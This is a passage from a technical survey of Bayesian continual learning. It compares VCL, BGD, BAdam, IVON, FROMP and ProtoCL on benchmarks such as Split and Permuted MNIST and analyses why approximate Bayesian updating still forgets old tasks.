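On ten Permuted MNIST tasks, VCL kept an average accuracy of 90%, against 86% for Synaptic Intelligence, 84% for EWC and 82% for a diagonal Laplace method. The other three methods benefited from a search over λ, which VCL's objective doesn't contain. On Split MNIST with separate output layers, VCL reached 97.0%, Synaptic Intelligence 98.9% and EWC only 63.1%. The EWC figure is hard to accept because it is well below what van de Ven got in the same setting with no penalty, so most of VCL's lead over EWC on this test probably comes from a weak baseline.

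VCL can also store a small subset of old data, called a coreset. It leaves these examples out of the weight distribution that it carries from task to task. Before making predictions, it updates a copy of that distribution on the coreset and uses the copy only for prediction. As Adel notes, this means no example counts twice. With 200 stored images per task, accuracy on Permuted MNIST rose from 90% to 93%, and with 5,000 it reached 95.5%. On Split MNIST, 40 images per task raised accuracy to about 98.4%, but this used a separate copy for each task, which requires the task label at test time. With a coreset, VCL is a replay method, so its results no longer isolate the effect of the weight distribution.

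### From VCL to the Laplace methods

Variational networks often classify better when the KL term is scaled down from the value the theory requires. In *Generalized Variational Continual Learning*, Loo, Swaroop and Turner (2020) multiplied this term by a factor β between 0 and 1, which is known as tempering, and found that the method changes from VCL to online EWC as β falls from 1 toward 0.

One weight is enough to see why. Suppose task 1 has curvature h and the original prior is too wide to matter. With tempering, the precision after task 1 is h/β instead of h. On task 2, the penalty for moving the mean is

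β × (h/β) × (μ − m)² / 2 = h(μ − m)² / 2

The two factors of β cancel, which leaves EWC's penalty with λ = 1, but the variance is now β/h. With h = 100 and β = 0.1, the variance is 0.001 instead of 0.01, although the mean moves exactly as before. As β approaches zero, the Gaussian narrows to a point and training measures the curvature only at that point, as a Laplace approximation does. VCL is at the other end of the range, with β = 1.

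Tempering therefore has the same drawback as tuning λ, because a setting chosen for accuracy changes the stated uncertainty. Loo and colleagues used values of β between 0.05 and 0.2, which would make the variance in the one-weight example 5 to 20 times too small. They drew weights from this narrowed distribution at test time and acknowledge that it keeps only part of the uncertainty.

They had a practical reason to temper, since plain VCL did much worse than online EWC on harder tests. The table gives average accuracy after the last task for models with a separate output layer for each task. The first test has six tasks of ten classes each, all from the CIFAR photographs, and the second uses eight different image datasets.

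| Method | CIFAR sequence | Eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| VCL | 44.2% | 26.9% |
| Online EWC | 77.1% | 62.8% |
| Tempered VCL | 70.6% | 49.0% |
| Tempered VCL with task-specific scaling | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Online EWC is a limiting case of tempered VCL, so tempered VCL should in principle never do worse. However, Loo and colleagues chose β = 0.2 after a search, and they believe optimisation is harder at smaller values.

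Overpruning causes much of VCL's trouble. The KL term pulls weights that the first task does not need back to their wide prior. Random draws of these weights then add noise to the unit they feed, and training suppresses the noise by giving the unit a strongly negative bias. Many units output zero whenever their input is negative, so this bias switches them off. The bias also ends up with a small variance, which keeps the unit off for later tasks. The method in the last row of the table gives each task its own scale and shift for every unit, so one task can switch a unit off while others still use it. These additions improved online EWC by an average of only 2.2%, but improved the variational methods by more than 10%, which supports the overpruning explanation. The task-specific scales and shifts require the task label.

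### Errors that accumulate from task to task

Each new VCL distribution approximates a target built from the previous approximation. If q₃, the distribution learned after task 3, is poor, its error carries into q₄ along with any new approximation error, and both carry into later distributions. *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning* (Melo, Abate and Gal, 2024) tries to limit this by tying each new distribution to several earlier ones.

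Suppose the method looks back two steps. The usual target for q_t is proportional to q_(t−1) × p(D_t | θ). If every approximation were exact, q_(t−1) would itself be proportional to q_(t−2) × p(D_(t−1) | θ), and one could start from q_(t−2) and fit both of the last two datasets. Averaging the two objectives gives

E_q[log p(D_t | θ) + ½ log p(D_(t−1) | θ)] − ½ KL(q_t ‖ q_(t−1)) − ½ KL(q_t ‖ q_(t−2))

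An error in q_(t−1) now enters through a term with half its former weight. Looking back n steps reduces the weight to 1/n. A second version favors more recent distributions, using the same geometric weighting as temporal-difference methods in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to predict rewards partly from its own later predictions.

The formula also contains the likelihood of old data, so the method has to replay some of that data and store past distributions. Melo and colleagues restricted the replay memory of every method in their tests. After ten Permuted MNIST tasks, average accuracy was 78% for VCL, 81% for VCL with a coreset, and 89% for the geometrically weighted version. An ordinary network trained on the same kind of limited memory reached 51%, so replay alone doesn't account for the result. After all ten tasks, accuracy on the first task had dropped to between 50%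 and 60% for the two VCL baselines but was still above 80% for the weighted version.

The gains were smaller on photographs. With AlexNet, a convolutional network much larger than those usually used on MNIST, accuracy after ten CIFAR-100 tasks rose from 66% to 71%, and on a reduced version of ImageNet from 51% to 56%. Looking further back helped only up to a point. Melo and colleagues also tempered the KL term to prevent overpruning, and their results depended on its weight, β. The experiments support the idea that old errors do harm, but they measured accuracy and so do not show whether the variances came closer to those of the true posterior.

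### Variance as a learning rate

VCL needs to know when one task ends, because that is when it replaces the prior. Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2018), in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes*, removed this requirement by treating every batch of examples as a new dataset. Setting the slopes of the variational objective to zero gives one equation for μ and one for σ, but each contains the new values on both sides. Their method, Bayesian Gradient Descent (BGD), evaluates the right-hand sides at the old values and takes a single step:

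μ ← μ − η σ² E[g]

σ ← σ √(1 + (½ σ E[gε])²) − ½ σ² E[gε]

As before, g is the slope of the loss at θ = μ + εσ, and E is an average over several draws of ε. The derivation gives η = 1, but Zeno and colleagues made η an adjustable learning rate because a single step can fall well short of the solution.

The first line is ordinary gradient descent with a separate learning rate, ησ², for each weight. The second line adjusts σ according to the curvature. Near μ, the slope at θ is about g(μ) + hεσ, where h is the curvature. Multiply this by ε and average. The first part vanishes because ε averages to zero, and the second becomes hσ because ε² averages to one. So E[gε] is about hσ, and with x = ½hσ² the update becomes

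σ ← σ (√(1 + x²) − x)

If the curvature is positive, x is positive and the factor in brackets is below 1, so σ shrinks. σ stays the same when the curvature is zero and grows when it is negative. When x is small, the step raises the precision 1/σ² by about h, as Bayes' rule does.

Consider two weights with the same gradient, 2, and the same curvature, 4, but different values of σ. With η = 1, one BGD step gives:

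| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| σ before the step | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Change in μ | −0.5 | −0.02 |
| σ after the step | 0.309 | 0.098 |
| Precision after the step | 10.5 | 104.1 |
| Precision by Bayes' rule | 8 | 104 |

The first weight moves 25 times as far as the second, although the gradient of the data loss is equally large for both. The comparison of precisions also shows that the single step is accurate when σ is small but underestimates the first weight's uncertainty.

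After one Permuted MNIST task, most of BGD's weights still had a σ close to the starting value of 0.06, while a small fraction had dropped far below it. More weights dropped with each later task. Zeno and colleagues take this as evidence that each task needs only some of the weights. Over a sequence of these tasks, with 300 passes through the data per task, BGD did about as well as VCL and Synaptic Intelligence without being told when the task changed. BGD is slower than ordinary gradient descent mainly because of the sampling. On CIFAR-10, ten draws per step made training 10.7 times slower, while two draws made it 2.4 times slower and gave the same accuracy.

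A sequel, *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes with Fixed-Point Updates* (2020), iterates the equations instead of stopping after one step, and derives them for Gaussians that allow correlated weights. It reports better results than earlier methods when task boundaries are unknown.

### Scaling by σ after each task

In *Uncertainty-guided Continual Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks*, Ebrahimi, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2019) multiply the learning rate for each mean by σ instead of σ², and recompute that rate only when a task ends. In the two-weight example, the first weight would move 5 times as far as the second instead of 25 times. They chose this rule by experiment. In a test with MNIST split into two tasks, scaling only the steps for μ gave 99.2% accuracy. Variants that also scaled the steps for σ, or that used |μ|/σ as the measure of importance, gave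 between 98.0% and 98.8%.

Their method, UCB, also departs from the Bayesian recursion by using the same fixed prior, a mixture of two Gaussians centred on zero, for every task. The objective for task 2 has no term that refers to task 1, and the steps for σ are not scaled down. A weight that mattered only to the first task moves slowly during the second, but its σ can grow, which would leave the weight less protected during the third.

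UCB nevertheless worked well on a sequence of eight image datasets with separate output layers. Its accuracy averaged 84.0%, almost the same as a Bayesian network trained on all eight together, while the same network trained in sequence without protection against forgetting averaged 43.1%. Ebrahimi and colleagues tuned their settings on the first two tasks only, which is closer to what a deployed system could do than the usual practice of tuning on the whole sequence.

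With one output layer and no task label, UCB scored 76.8% on the eight datasets, against 47.6% without protection. On MNIST in the same setting, the unprotected network forgot almost nothing and scored 98.1%, so UCB's 98.7% is not evidence that it prevents forgetting, even though that score looks far better than any other in the single-headed literature.

### BAdam

BGD learns slowly, and Foster and Brintrup suspected that this was why it forgets. While μ is far from a minimum, σ stays large, and weights with a large σ are free to change. Their method, BAdam, keeps BGD's rule for σ but takes the step for μ from Adam, a widely used optimiser:

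μ ← μ − η σ² ḡ / (√s + 10⁻⁸)

Here ḡ and s are running averages of the gradient and its square, both corrected for starting at zero. When a gradient is steady, the ratio is close to 1 or −1, whatever the gradient's size. In the two-weight example, BAdam would lower the means by 0.25 and 0.01, and would do the same if both gradients were a hundred times larger. On CIFAR-10, BAdam learned much faster than BGD and about as fast as Adam.

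The main tests used Split MNIST and Split FashionMNIST, which divides ten kinds of clothing into pairs in the same way. Both were class-incremental, with a single output layer. In the "gradual" versions, neighbouring tasks overlapped, no method received task labels, and each image appeared only once. The table gives final average accuracy.

| Method | Split MNIST | Split FashionMNIST | Permuted MNIST | Gradual Split MNIST | Gradual Split FashionMNIST |
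|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 20% | 21% | 65% | 20% | 20% |
| BAdam | 41% | 31% | 81% | 41% | 25% |
| BGD | 20% | 21% | 76% | 20% | 14% |
| EWC | 20% | 21% | 76% | 20% | 21% |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 21% | 23% | 85% | 13% | 13% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 20% | 21% | 75% | 20% | 20% |
| VCL | 20% | 20% | 51% | 24% | 23% |

BAdam is the only method that clearly improves on no protection in both ordinary class-incremental tests. Its reported spread between runs is 7 points on each class-incremental test, so its lead over VCL in the last column is weak evidence that it performs better. BAdam's 41% accuracy is also less than half of what plain replay reached in van de Ven and colleagues' comparison.

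Some of the baseline results may be unreliable. VCL scored 51% on Permuted MNIST, worse than using no protection against forgetting, whereas Nguyen and colleagues reported 90% after ten tasks and Ebrahimi and colleagues got 88.8% by running the original code. Foster and Brintrup attribute the 51% to underfitting. In the three ordinary tests, they tuned the settings for BAdam, BGD and Memory Aware Synapses, but took those for EWC, Synaptic Intelligence and VCL from an earlier paper. This probably matters little for EWC on Split MNIST, since other groups also get about 20%.

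It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the variances. With the published settings for Split MNIST (η = 0.01 and a starting σ of 0.011), the formula gives steps of about a millionth. Steps that small would slow forgetting even if every weight had the same σ. The comparison doesn't include a run with σ held at its starting value, which would separate the effect of selective protection from that of generally slow learning.

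Another result suggests that weight protection may not be the most important factor here. Zeno and colleagues made a small change to class-incremental training by training only the outputs for classes that appear in each batch. This requires no information beyond the training labels. On Split MNIST, it raised BGD's accuracy from 19.6% to 46.3%, but it raised the accuracy of ordinary gradient descent, which has no weight protection, from 19.5% to 52.7%. The networks and training times differ from Foster and Brintrup's, so the figures can't be used to rank BAdam against these methods. They do show that a method can exceed 41% on this benchmark without measuring weight uncertainty.

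### Does σ measure posterior uncertainty?

In BGD and BAdam, the starting σ is the width of the prior. In practice, researchers tune it for accuracy, as they do λ in EWC, although a Bayesian would set it to express what is known about the weights before any data arrive. For Split MNIST, Zeno and colleagues started σ at 0.02 in the task-incremental, 0.05 in the domain-incremental and 0.017 in the class-incremental setting. The images are the same in all three, but the largest starting variance (σ²) is almost nine times the smallest. Foster and Brintrup report that BGD and BAdam are fairly sensitive to this choice.

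The prior's centre is even harder to defend as a statement of belief. BGD starts each mean at a random number. In the first layer of Zeno and colleagues' class-incremental network, these numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.037, while σ is 0.017. Taken literally, the prior means that each weight almost certainly lies close to a number the computer has just drawn at random. Another run would centre equally narrow priors on different numbers.

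A small initial σ also changes slowly as data arrive. A σ of 0.01 is a precision of 10,000, so the data must add 30,000 to the precision to halve σ. Starting from 0.06, halving σ takes only about 830. When Foster and Brintrup trained BGD on Split MNIST from a σ of 0.01, almost all its values finished close to where they began, while BAdam's spread out more. They interpret the wider spread as a better estimate of which weights matter. But BGD's values did spread out in Zeno and colleagues' runs, which started at 0.06 and lasted 300 passes per task, so the clustering near 0.01 in Foster and Brintrup's results probably reflects the initial σ and the length of training as much as the method. Where σ has hardly moved, its value mainly reflects the grid search used to choose the initial σ.

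Repeated passes over the data cause the opposite error. BGD's derivation assumes that each batch is new, but in practice training goes through the same images many times. Each pass adds their curvature to the precision again, so 300 passes in effect count every image 300 times.

A further problem is that BAdam's step for μ does not come from the variational objective. Dividing by the typical size of the gradient removes information about the strength of the evidence. In a Bayesian update, strong evidence should move a weight further than weak evidence does, but in BAdam a steady gradient of 200 moves it no further than a steady gradient of 2. BAdam's σ still responds to curvature, so it can be a useful guide to which weights to protect, but the pair (μ, σ) is not an approximate posterior in the sense that VCL's is.

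VCL's variances have a better claim to represent uncertainty, since the prior stays fixed throughout a task and extra passes over the data only bring training closer to the same optimum. However, Nguyen and colleagues started each variance at 10⁻⁶ under a prior with variance 1, so if training stops early, the small variances may be left over from initialization. Tempering also deliberately narrows the distribution.

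These faults may matter little for protecting old tasks, because protection depends mostly on how uncertain each weight is relative to the others. In BGD's step for μ, multiplying every σ by 10 and dividing η by 100 leaves the learning rates unchanged. But weights drawn for a prediction would then scatter ten times as widely around their means, which could greatly change the network's confidence. A search for the best accuracy can therefore find a σ that protects old tasks well but gives the wrong amount of uncertainty. Foster and Brintrup describe the uncertainty of both methods as calibrated, but their experiments measure accuracy and speed of learning.

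### Variational optimisers for larger networks

In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) trained the language model GPT-2 and a family of image networks from scratch with a variational optimiser called Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON). It matched or outperformed Adam with nearly the same amount of computation, and gave better predictive uncertainty. These results challenged many researchers' long-held belief that variational training did not work for large networks.

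IVON estimates curvature much as BGD does. At each step it draws one set of weights θ, computes the gradient g there, and estimates each weight's curvature as g(θ − μ)/σ². Since θ − μ = εσ, this equals gε/σ, which averages to about h. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), an earlier related method needed a separate calculation for every example, whereas IVON uses the gradient that training already computes.

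The difference lies in what IVON does with the estimate. It keeps a running average h and sets

σ = 1 / √(λ(h + δ))

where δ is the strength of an ordinary penalty on large weights. The pseudocode in *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) sets λ to the number of training examples. Going through the data again refreshes the average instead of adding to a total, so IVON avoids BGD's repeated counting. Its σ also depends less on the starting value, which fades from the average. The user can still change λ, though. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) uses IVON's random draws to make a model explore during reinforcement learning, where the useful amount of noise depends on the training goal as well as on what the data have established.

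IVON can improve uncertainty estimates even without averaging predictions over weights. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) includes a test of how well networks trained on Fashion-MNIST separate its clothing images from handwritten characters. IVON's AUC was 0.82, against 0.65 for AdamW, a common variant of Adam. A single prediction from IVON's mean weights scored 0.80, so most of the gain came from how IVON trained the network, and only a little from averaging over the weight distribution.

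These experiments don't test forgetting, and standard IVON has no mechanism to prevent it. Its penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same strength, and its running average gradually replaces the old task's curvature with the new task's. To follow the Bayesian recursion, IVON would have to keep the old means and precisions and use them in place of the uniform penalty, as VCL does.

Earlier variational versions of Adam combine variational weight distributions with variance-scaled updates, though only in small networks. On ten Permuted MNIST tasks, Ebrahimi and colleagues list 86.3% accuracy for VCL with Vadam, which adds Gaussian noise to the weights during Adam's steps, and 90.5% for VCL with a natural-gradient version of Adam. Their own run of the original VCL code reached 88.8%, so the newer optimisers did not consistently reduce forgetting on this benchmark.

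## Why Bayesian updating can still forget

In principle, exact Bayesian updating lets a learner delete old data without losing what it learned from them, but methods built on it still forget almost everything from earlier tasks on class-incremental tests. This may be because the approximate posterior is too crude, because no setting of the model's weights suits every task, or because a later task has so much more data that it outweighs an earlier one.

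### What a fair test requires

Farquhar and Gal (2018) argued in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* that the usual experiments made prior-based methods look better than they were. They proposed five requirements for a fair test and illustrated them with a Mars rover that has to adapt to new terrain without forgetting how to drive on the old.

| Requirement | Why the rover needs it | Experiment that breaks it |
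|---|---|---|
| New inputs resemble old ones | New ground looks confusingly like familiar ground | Permuted MNIST |
| All tasks share one output layer | The same motors work on every terrain | Multi-headed Split MNIST |
| No task label at test time | A rover that always knew its terrain could switch between separate models | Multi-headed Split MNIST |
| No unlimited retraining on old tasks | The rover would have to drive back | The Atari games used to test EWC |
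| More than two tasks | The rover keeps meeting new terrain | Training on one dataset and then on a second |

Farquhar and Gal argue that Permuted MNIST is a best case for continual learning because a newly scrambled digit doesn't resemble anything the network has seen, so the network starts the new task uncertain. In most real settings, a new input resembles an old class, and the network starts out confident and wrong.

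Class-incremental, single-headed Split MNIST is the simplest experiment that meets all five requirements. On this test, both EWC and VCL without stored data classified only the latest pair of digits correctly. Storing 40 examples per task helped VCL considerably. But a control with the same stored examples did just as well, even though it returned to the original prior before every task and so inherited nothing from earlier posteriors. Farquhar and Gal (2019), in *A Unifying Bayesian View of Continual Learning*, conclude that the stored examples accounted for all of the combined method's performance.

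A learner can use stored or artificial examples to estimate how well the current weights fit the old data, instead of relying on the prior. Farquhar and Gal's version, variational generative replay, trains an image generator on each task and mixes the generated digits into later training. It was the only method compared that solved the single-headed test almost perfectly.

With a separate output layer for each task, all the methods did well. They also did well with a single output layer trained in the ordinary way if, at test time, the experimenters ignored every output outside the correct pair. So VCL could still tell 0 from 1 but could no longer recognise that a 0 was not an 8, much as van de Ven and colleagues suggested for EWC. Replacing the digits with images of clothing made the test harder but did not change the ranking, and the prior-based methods still did poorly after going through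 the tasks several times.

In his doctoral thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), Farquhar adds that a network can solve multi-headed Split MNIST without the correct posterior over its weights. The network in that test represents several functions that share some weights, but the ordinary recursion describes only one. High accuracy on this test is therefore weak evidence that a method approximates the posterior well.

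### Passing on a better posterior

Approximating the posterior with a mean-field Gaussian is a likely cause of forgetting. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that even in linear regression with four data points, repeated variational updates with such a Gaussian give different answers depending on the order in which the points arrive, while exact updates give the same answer in every order.

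Kessler and colleagues tested whether a much better approximation of the posterior would stop a neural network from forgetting. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which draws weight settings from the posterior without assuming that it is Gaussian. HMC gives the weights a random push, follows the slope of the log posterior in small steps, and then accepts or rejects the resulting weights. The acceptance rule ensures that, in the long run, each region of weight space is sampled in proportion to its posterior probability. HMC is too slow for most practical networks, but researchers judge faster methods against it.

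The network had ten hidden units and classified points in a plane as circles or squares. The five tasks formed a domain-incremental sequence, and each covered a different stretch of a boundary that ran from left to right. The same network classified every test point correctly when trained on all five tasks together, so it had enough capacity for them.

After the first task, HMC produces a list of sampled weight settings. This list can't serve directly as the prior for the next run, because HMC has to compute the prior density and its gradient at whatever weights it visits. Kessler and colleagues therefore fitted a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several Gaussians, to the samples and used that as the prior for the second task. They repeated these steps through all five tasks.

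The network still forgot. Over ten repetitions, it did little better than single-headed VCL, which uses a simple Gaussian, and multi-headed VCL clearly outperformed it. Kessler and colleagues infer that multi-headed VCL preserves knowledge through its separate output layers, not through the posterior passed between tasks. Results were similar on a second set of five toy tasks.

They checked several possible faults. The sampling runs had converged, and the samples were about as independent as in earlier work with HMC. Weights drawn from the fitted mixture were as accurate on the current task as the HMC samples. They also tried normalizing flows, which can represent more complicated distributions than a mixture, but the results depended heavily on the random seed and the next round of sampling became numerically unstable.

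They think the density estimate is the weak point, because the mixture removes probability from regions of weight space that the next task needs. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. Each task had 20 sampling runs of 10,000 steps, which gives at most 200,000 samples. If the weights that also solve the second task hold one millionth of the posterior after the first, the samples would probably include none of them. An exact posterior would still give these weights their small but correct probability, and data from the second task could then raise it close to 1. The mixture's density in that region is only extrapolated from samples elsewhere, and it may be no higher than at weights that fail the first task. Accuracy on the current task cannot reveal this fault, because it depends on the regions where samples are plentiful.

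The experiment shows that a posterior can be detailed, multi-peaked and accurate on the current task and still be a poor prior for the next one. This is discouraging for mean-field methods, which keep far less of the posterior's detail. The experiment does not show that exact updating fails in a well-specified network, because only the first task had an exact prior and every later run started from a fitted one.

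### Exact inference with the wrong model

Kessler and colleagues also give an example in which the inference is exact but the learner still does badly on its old task. Observations arrive one at a time, and the model assumes they all scatter around a single unknown mean θ with known noise σ. The task 1 data actually scatter around −1 and the task 2 data around +1. The model is misspecified because no single value of θ fits both tasks.

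With a flat prior, the posterior mean after n observations is their average, and the posterior standard deviation is σ/√n. Suppose that σ = 0.5 and that task 1 supplies 110 observations with an average of −1. The posterior is then centred on −1, and the model's 95% interval for a new observation covers about 95% of task 1 data. Task 2 then supplies another 110 observations, with an average of +1. The posterior mean moves to 0, and its standard deviation falls to 0.5/√220, or about 0.034.

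The posterior is now tightly concentrated around a value that is wrong for both tasks. The predictive variance for a new observation is the noise variance plus the posterior variance of θ, which gives a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.034²), or about 0.501, and a 95% interval from −0.98 to 0.98. Half of task 1 observations fall below −1, so the interval misses slightly more than half of them. The second column of the table repeats the calculation for 20 observations from task 1 and 200 from task 2, the unbalanced case that Kessler and colleagues also consider.

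| | 110 observations, then 110 | 20 observations, then 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0 | 0.82 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 95% interval for a new observation | −0.98 to 0.98 | −0.16 to 1.80 |
| Task 1 data inside the interval | 49% | 5% |
| Task 2 data inside the interval | 49% | 94% |

The stated uncertainty about θ is the same in both columns because σ/√n depends on the number of observations and not on their values. More data would not help. With 1,100 observations from each task, the standard deviation of θ would fall to about 0.011, and the interval would cover 48% of either task's data.

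A learner that saw all 220 observations in random order would reach the same posterior, and so would one that replayed every old observation, so the sequence isn't the cause either. The remedy is a better model, such as a mixture with two means. But somebody has to choose the model before the later tasks arrive, and Kessler and colleagues point out that only data from all the tasks can confirm the choice.

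Estimating the noise as well would correct the model's interval but not its prediction. In the balanced case, the 220 observations have an overall standard deviation of about 1.12, so the 95% interval would run from roughly −2.2 to 2.2 and cover 99% of the data from each task. The model's best single guess would still be 0, where observations from either task are uncommon. The interval would give fair warning of the model's errors, but the model would still have lost what it had learned about task 1.

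Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian updating does not forget, even when the model is misspecified. Their theorem is consistent with this example because they define forgetting differently. In their test, a learner generates imaginary data from its own predictions, updates on those data, and averages the resulting predictions. If the average differs from what the learner predicted beforehand, the update has destroyed information. In the scalar example, imaginary observations drawn after task 1 fall evenly on both sides of −1, so the average prediction does not change and the learner passes. The real observations from task 2 then pull the prediction to 0, which counts as a justified update under this definition. Kessler and colleagues, like most people who would deploy such a system, use forgetting to mean a loss of performance on an old task.

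The guarantee requires exact updates. Sanati and colleagues state that it does not extend to approximate methods such as variational inference, which VCL uses, and the Laplace approximation, which EWC uses.

### When one task has more data

In the unbalanced column of the table, coverage of task 1 drops from 49% to 5%. But across a whole test set with the same 20-to-200 mix, the interval would cover about 85% of observations, which looks like only mild overconfidence.

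Kessler and colleagues extend the argument to neural networks. They treat the loss for each data point as quadratic, approximate the network by a linear function of its weights, and assume that the best weights drift only slightly from one step to the next. The posterior mean of a weight is then a weighted combination of its old mean and a term from the new data, as in the scalar example. If the new task has far more data, the term from that data dominates.

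This result depends on a conflict between the tasks. If the data for both tasks scattered around +1, 200 further observations would only sharpen the estimate from the first 20. Imbalance alone does no harm to an exact learner whose model can fit every task. When the model or the approximation forces a compromise, imbalance determines which task the model fits less well. In a deployed system, that would often be the rare condition, since common conditions supply most of the data. Giving old data less weight, a common remedy for models that adapt too slowly, would make this problem worse.

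### The perfect-memory theorem

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, asked how much a continual learner has to remember, whatever its method. They set a performance criterion, such as an average error below some limit, and each task then has a set of weight settings that meet it. For any sequence of tasks from a given family, an optimal learner's weights must always lie in the intersection of the sets for the tasks seen so far.

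Suppose a model has one weight that can be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The values 1 and 4 pass task A, and the learner settles on 1. The values 2 and 4 pass task B, so only 4 passes both. If the learner stores only its current weight and penalises distance from it when learning task B, it will choose 2 and fail task A. To choose correctly, it also needs a record that 4 passes task A.

Knoblauch and colleagues generalise this. Weight settings are interchangeable if they solve exactly the same tasks in the family. A learner has perfect memory if it can reconstruct at least one member of every interchangeable group that the tasks so far have not ruled out. The simplest version of the theorem assumes that, for each group, some possible task can be solved only by the weights in that group. If the learner has not retained whether a group solves the old tasks, the next task may be one that only that group solves,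 and the learner will be unable to determine whether those weights also solve the old ones. An optimal learner therefore needs perfect memory. A more general version of the theorem reaches the same conclusion under weaker but more technical conditions.

A learner can have perfect memory without storing every training image. In the scalar example, the average and the number of observations are enough to compute the exact posterior. Knoblauch and colleagues include Bayesian methods in their framework by treating the whole posterior as what the learner stores. For a neural network, that posterior is a function with a value for every possible setting of the weights, and no short summary of it is known. A mean-field Gaussian approximates it with two numbers per weight, a mean and a variance.

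The theorem also concerns guarantees for the worst task sequence in a broad family. It does not establish how much memory a robot would need for the kinds of terrain it is likely to meet, and a narrower family of tasks could require much less. It also does not measure how badly a learner with imperfect memory would perform.

The title also claims that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. The paper's example of this is not convincing. It uses a linear model whose error on each data point must stay below a limit, so each point contributes two linear inequalities. Finding weights that satisfy a list of linear inequalities is linear programming, which computers do efficiently. A learner that had kept the list could solve the problem, so the obstacle in this example is memory, not computation.

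Knoblauch and colleagues use the theorem to explain why replay usually beats penalties on the weights. Stored examples approximate the old tasks, so the learner can check new weights against them. A penalty instead assumes a particular shape for the region of acceptable weights, usually an ellipsoid around the last solution, and the true region may look quite different. This explanation fits Farquhar and Gal's results, but the theorem does not prove that a small sample of old images is the best use of limited memory.

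### Constraining outputs instead of weights

A weight penalty can also discourage changes that do not affect the network's outputs. If two hidden units swap places, together with all their connections, every output stays the same, but the penalty may be very large. Function-space methods avoid this by penalising changes in the outputs instead.

Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*, introduced a method of this kind, called FROMP. After each task it stores the examples that are hardest to classify. In a two-class problem it ranks them by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This is 0.25 for an undecided prediction and about 0.01 for one made with 99% confidence, so the stored examples tend to lie near the boundary between the classes. During later training, FROMP adds the penalty

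(τ/2) Σ_s (m_s − m*_s)ᵀ K_s⁻¹ (m_s − m*_s)

Here m_s lists the current predictions on the stored examples from task s, m*_s lists the predictions made before the new task began, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The matrix K_s contains the variances and covariances of those predictions. FROMP calculates them from a diagonal Laplace approximation over the weights, so weight variance still matters, but only through its effect on the outputs. With τ = 1 and no correlations, moving a prediction by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the penalty if its variance is 0.01 and 50 if its variance is 0.0001.

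FROMP reached 94.9% on ten Permuted MNIST tasks with 200 stored examples per task, and 99.0% on multi-headed Split MNIST with 40. These are the easier tests, and a better-tuned version of VCL reached 93% and 98.4% on them without stored data. Pan and colleagues also replaced K_s with a matrix that treats all predictions alike. With randomly chosen examples, this lowered accuracy on Permuted MNIST from 94.6% to 87.9%, so the uncertainty estimates helped there. With carefully chosen examples, accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, and on a sequence of CIFAR photographs the estimates made no significant difference. On the photographs, careful selection helped more when memory was short, raising average accuracy from 45% to 70% with ten examples per task.

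Pan and colleagues advise against using methods like theirs for mission-critical problems until theoretical guarantees exist.

Sequential function-space variational inference (S-FSVI) applies the same idea to VCL by replacing the KL term on the weights with one that compares distributions over the network's outputs. It too stores old examples. Kessler and colleagues tested both methods and one of their own in the harder class-incremental setting.

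### Class prototypes

Kessler and colleagues propose Prototypical Bayesian Continual Learning (ProtoCL), which keeps a posterior over class means instead of the network's weights. An ordinary network turns each image into a short list of numbers, 128 for digits and 32 for photographs. ProtoCL models the lists for each class as scattered around a mean, or prototype. It keeps a Gaussian posterior for each prototype and a distribution over how common each class is. To classify an image, it compares the image's list with every prototype and combines the result with the class frequencies.

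The prototype updates have exact formulas, like those for the scalar example. But each class has its own mean, so observations from one class do not shift another class's mean. If the two tasks in the scalar example were two classes, the learner would keep one prototype near −1 and another near +1, each with a standard deviation of about 0.048 after 110 observations.

The network that produces the lists can still forget, so ProtoCL stores 200 examples per task and mixes them into later training. The table gives average class-incremental accuracy from the comparison by Kessler and colleagues.

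| Method | Old examples stored per task | Split MNIST | Split FashionMNIST | Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCL | None | 33.0% | 32.8% | Not reported |
| VCL with a coreset | 200 | 53.0% | 61.1% | Not reported |
| FROMP | 200 | 84.4% | 68.5% | 48.9% |
| S-FSVI | 200 | 92.9% | 80.6% | 50.9% |
| ProtoCL | 200 | 93.7% | 82.7% | 55.8% |

ProtoCL and S-FSVI have similar accuracy on the two easier datasets, but ProtoCL trains much faster. On Split CIFAR-10, it took about six minutes, while S-FSVI took more than twelve hours. On Split CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, ProtoCL reached only 24.0% accuracy and S-FSVI only 20.0%.

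Stored data probably explain most of the gap between the last three rows and VCL. Plain replay with the same number of stored images (100 per digit) scored 88.8% on Split MNIST in the comparison by van de Ven and colleagues. FROMP scored lower than that, and the two best methods scored four or five points higher. The networks and training schedules differed, so even this advantage is uncertain. Because all three methods rely on stored data, a hospital that must delete its patients' records could not use any of them.

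ProtoCL's posterior omits much of the learner's uncertainty. The network that produces the lists has a single value for each weight, and Kessler and colleagues fixed the scatter within each class in advance. The algorithm as written also updates the prototypes at every training step, so it counts each image again on every pass through the data, as BGD does. The MNIST tests used 50 passes. The prototypes' variances can be far too small even when the prototypes separate the classes well.

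### One posterior per task

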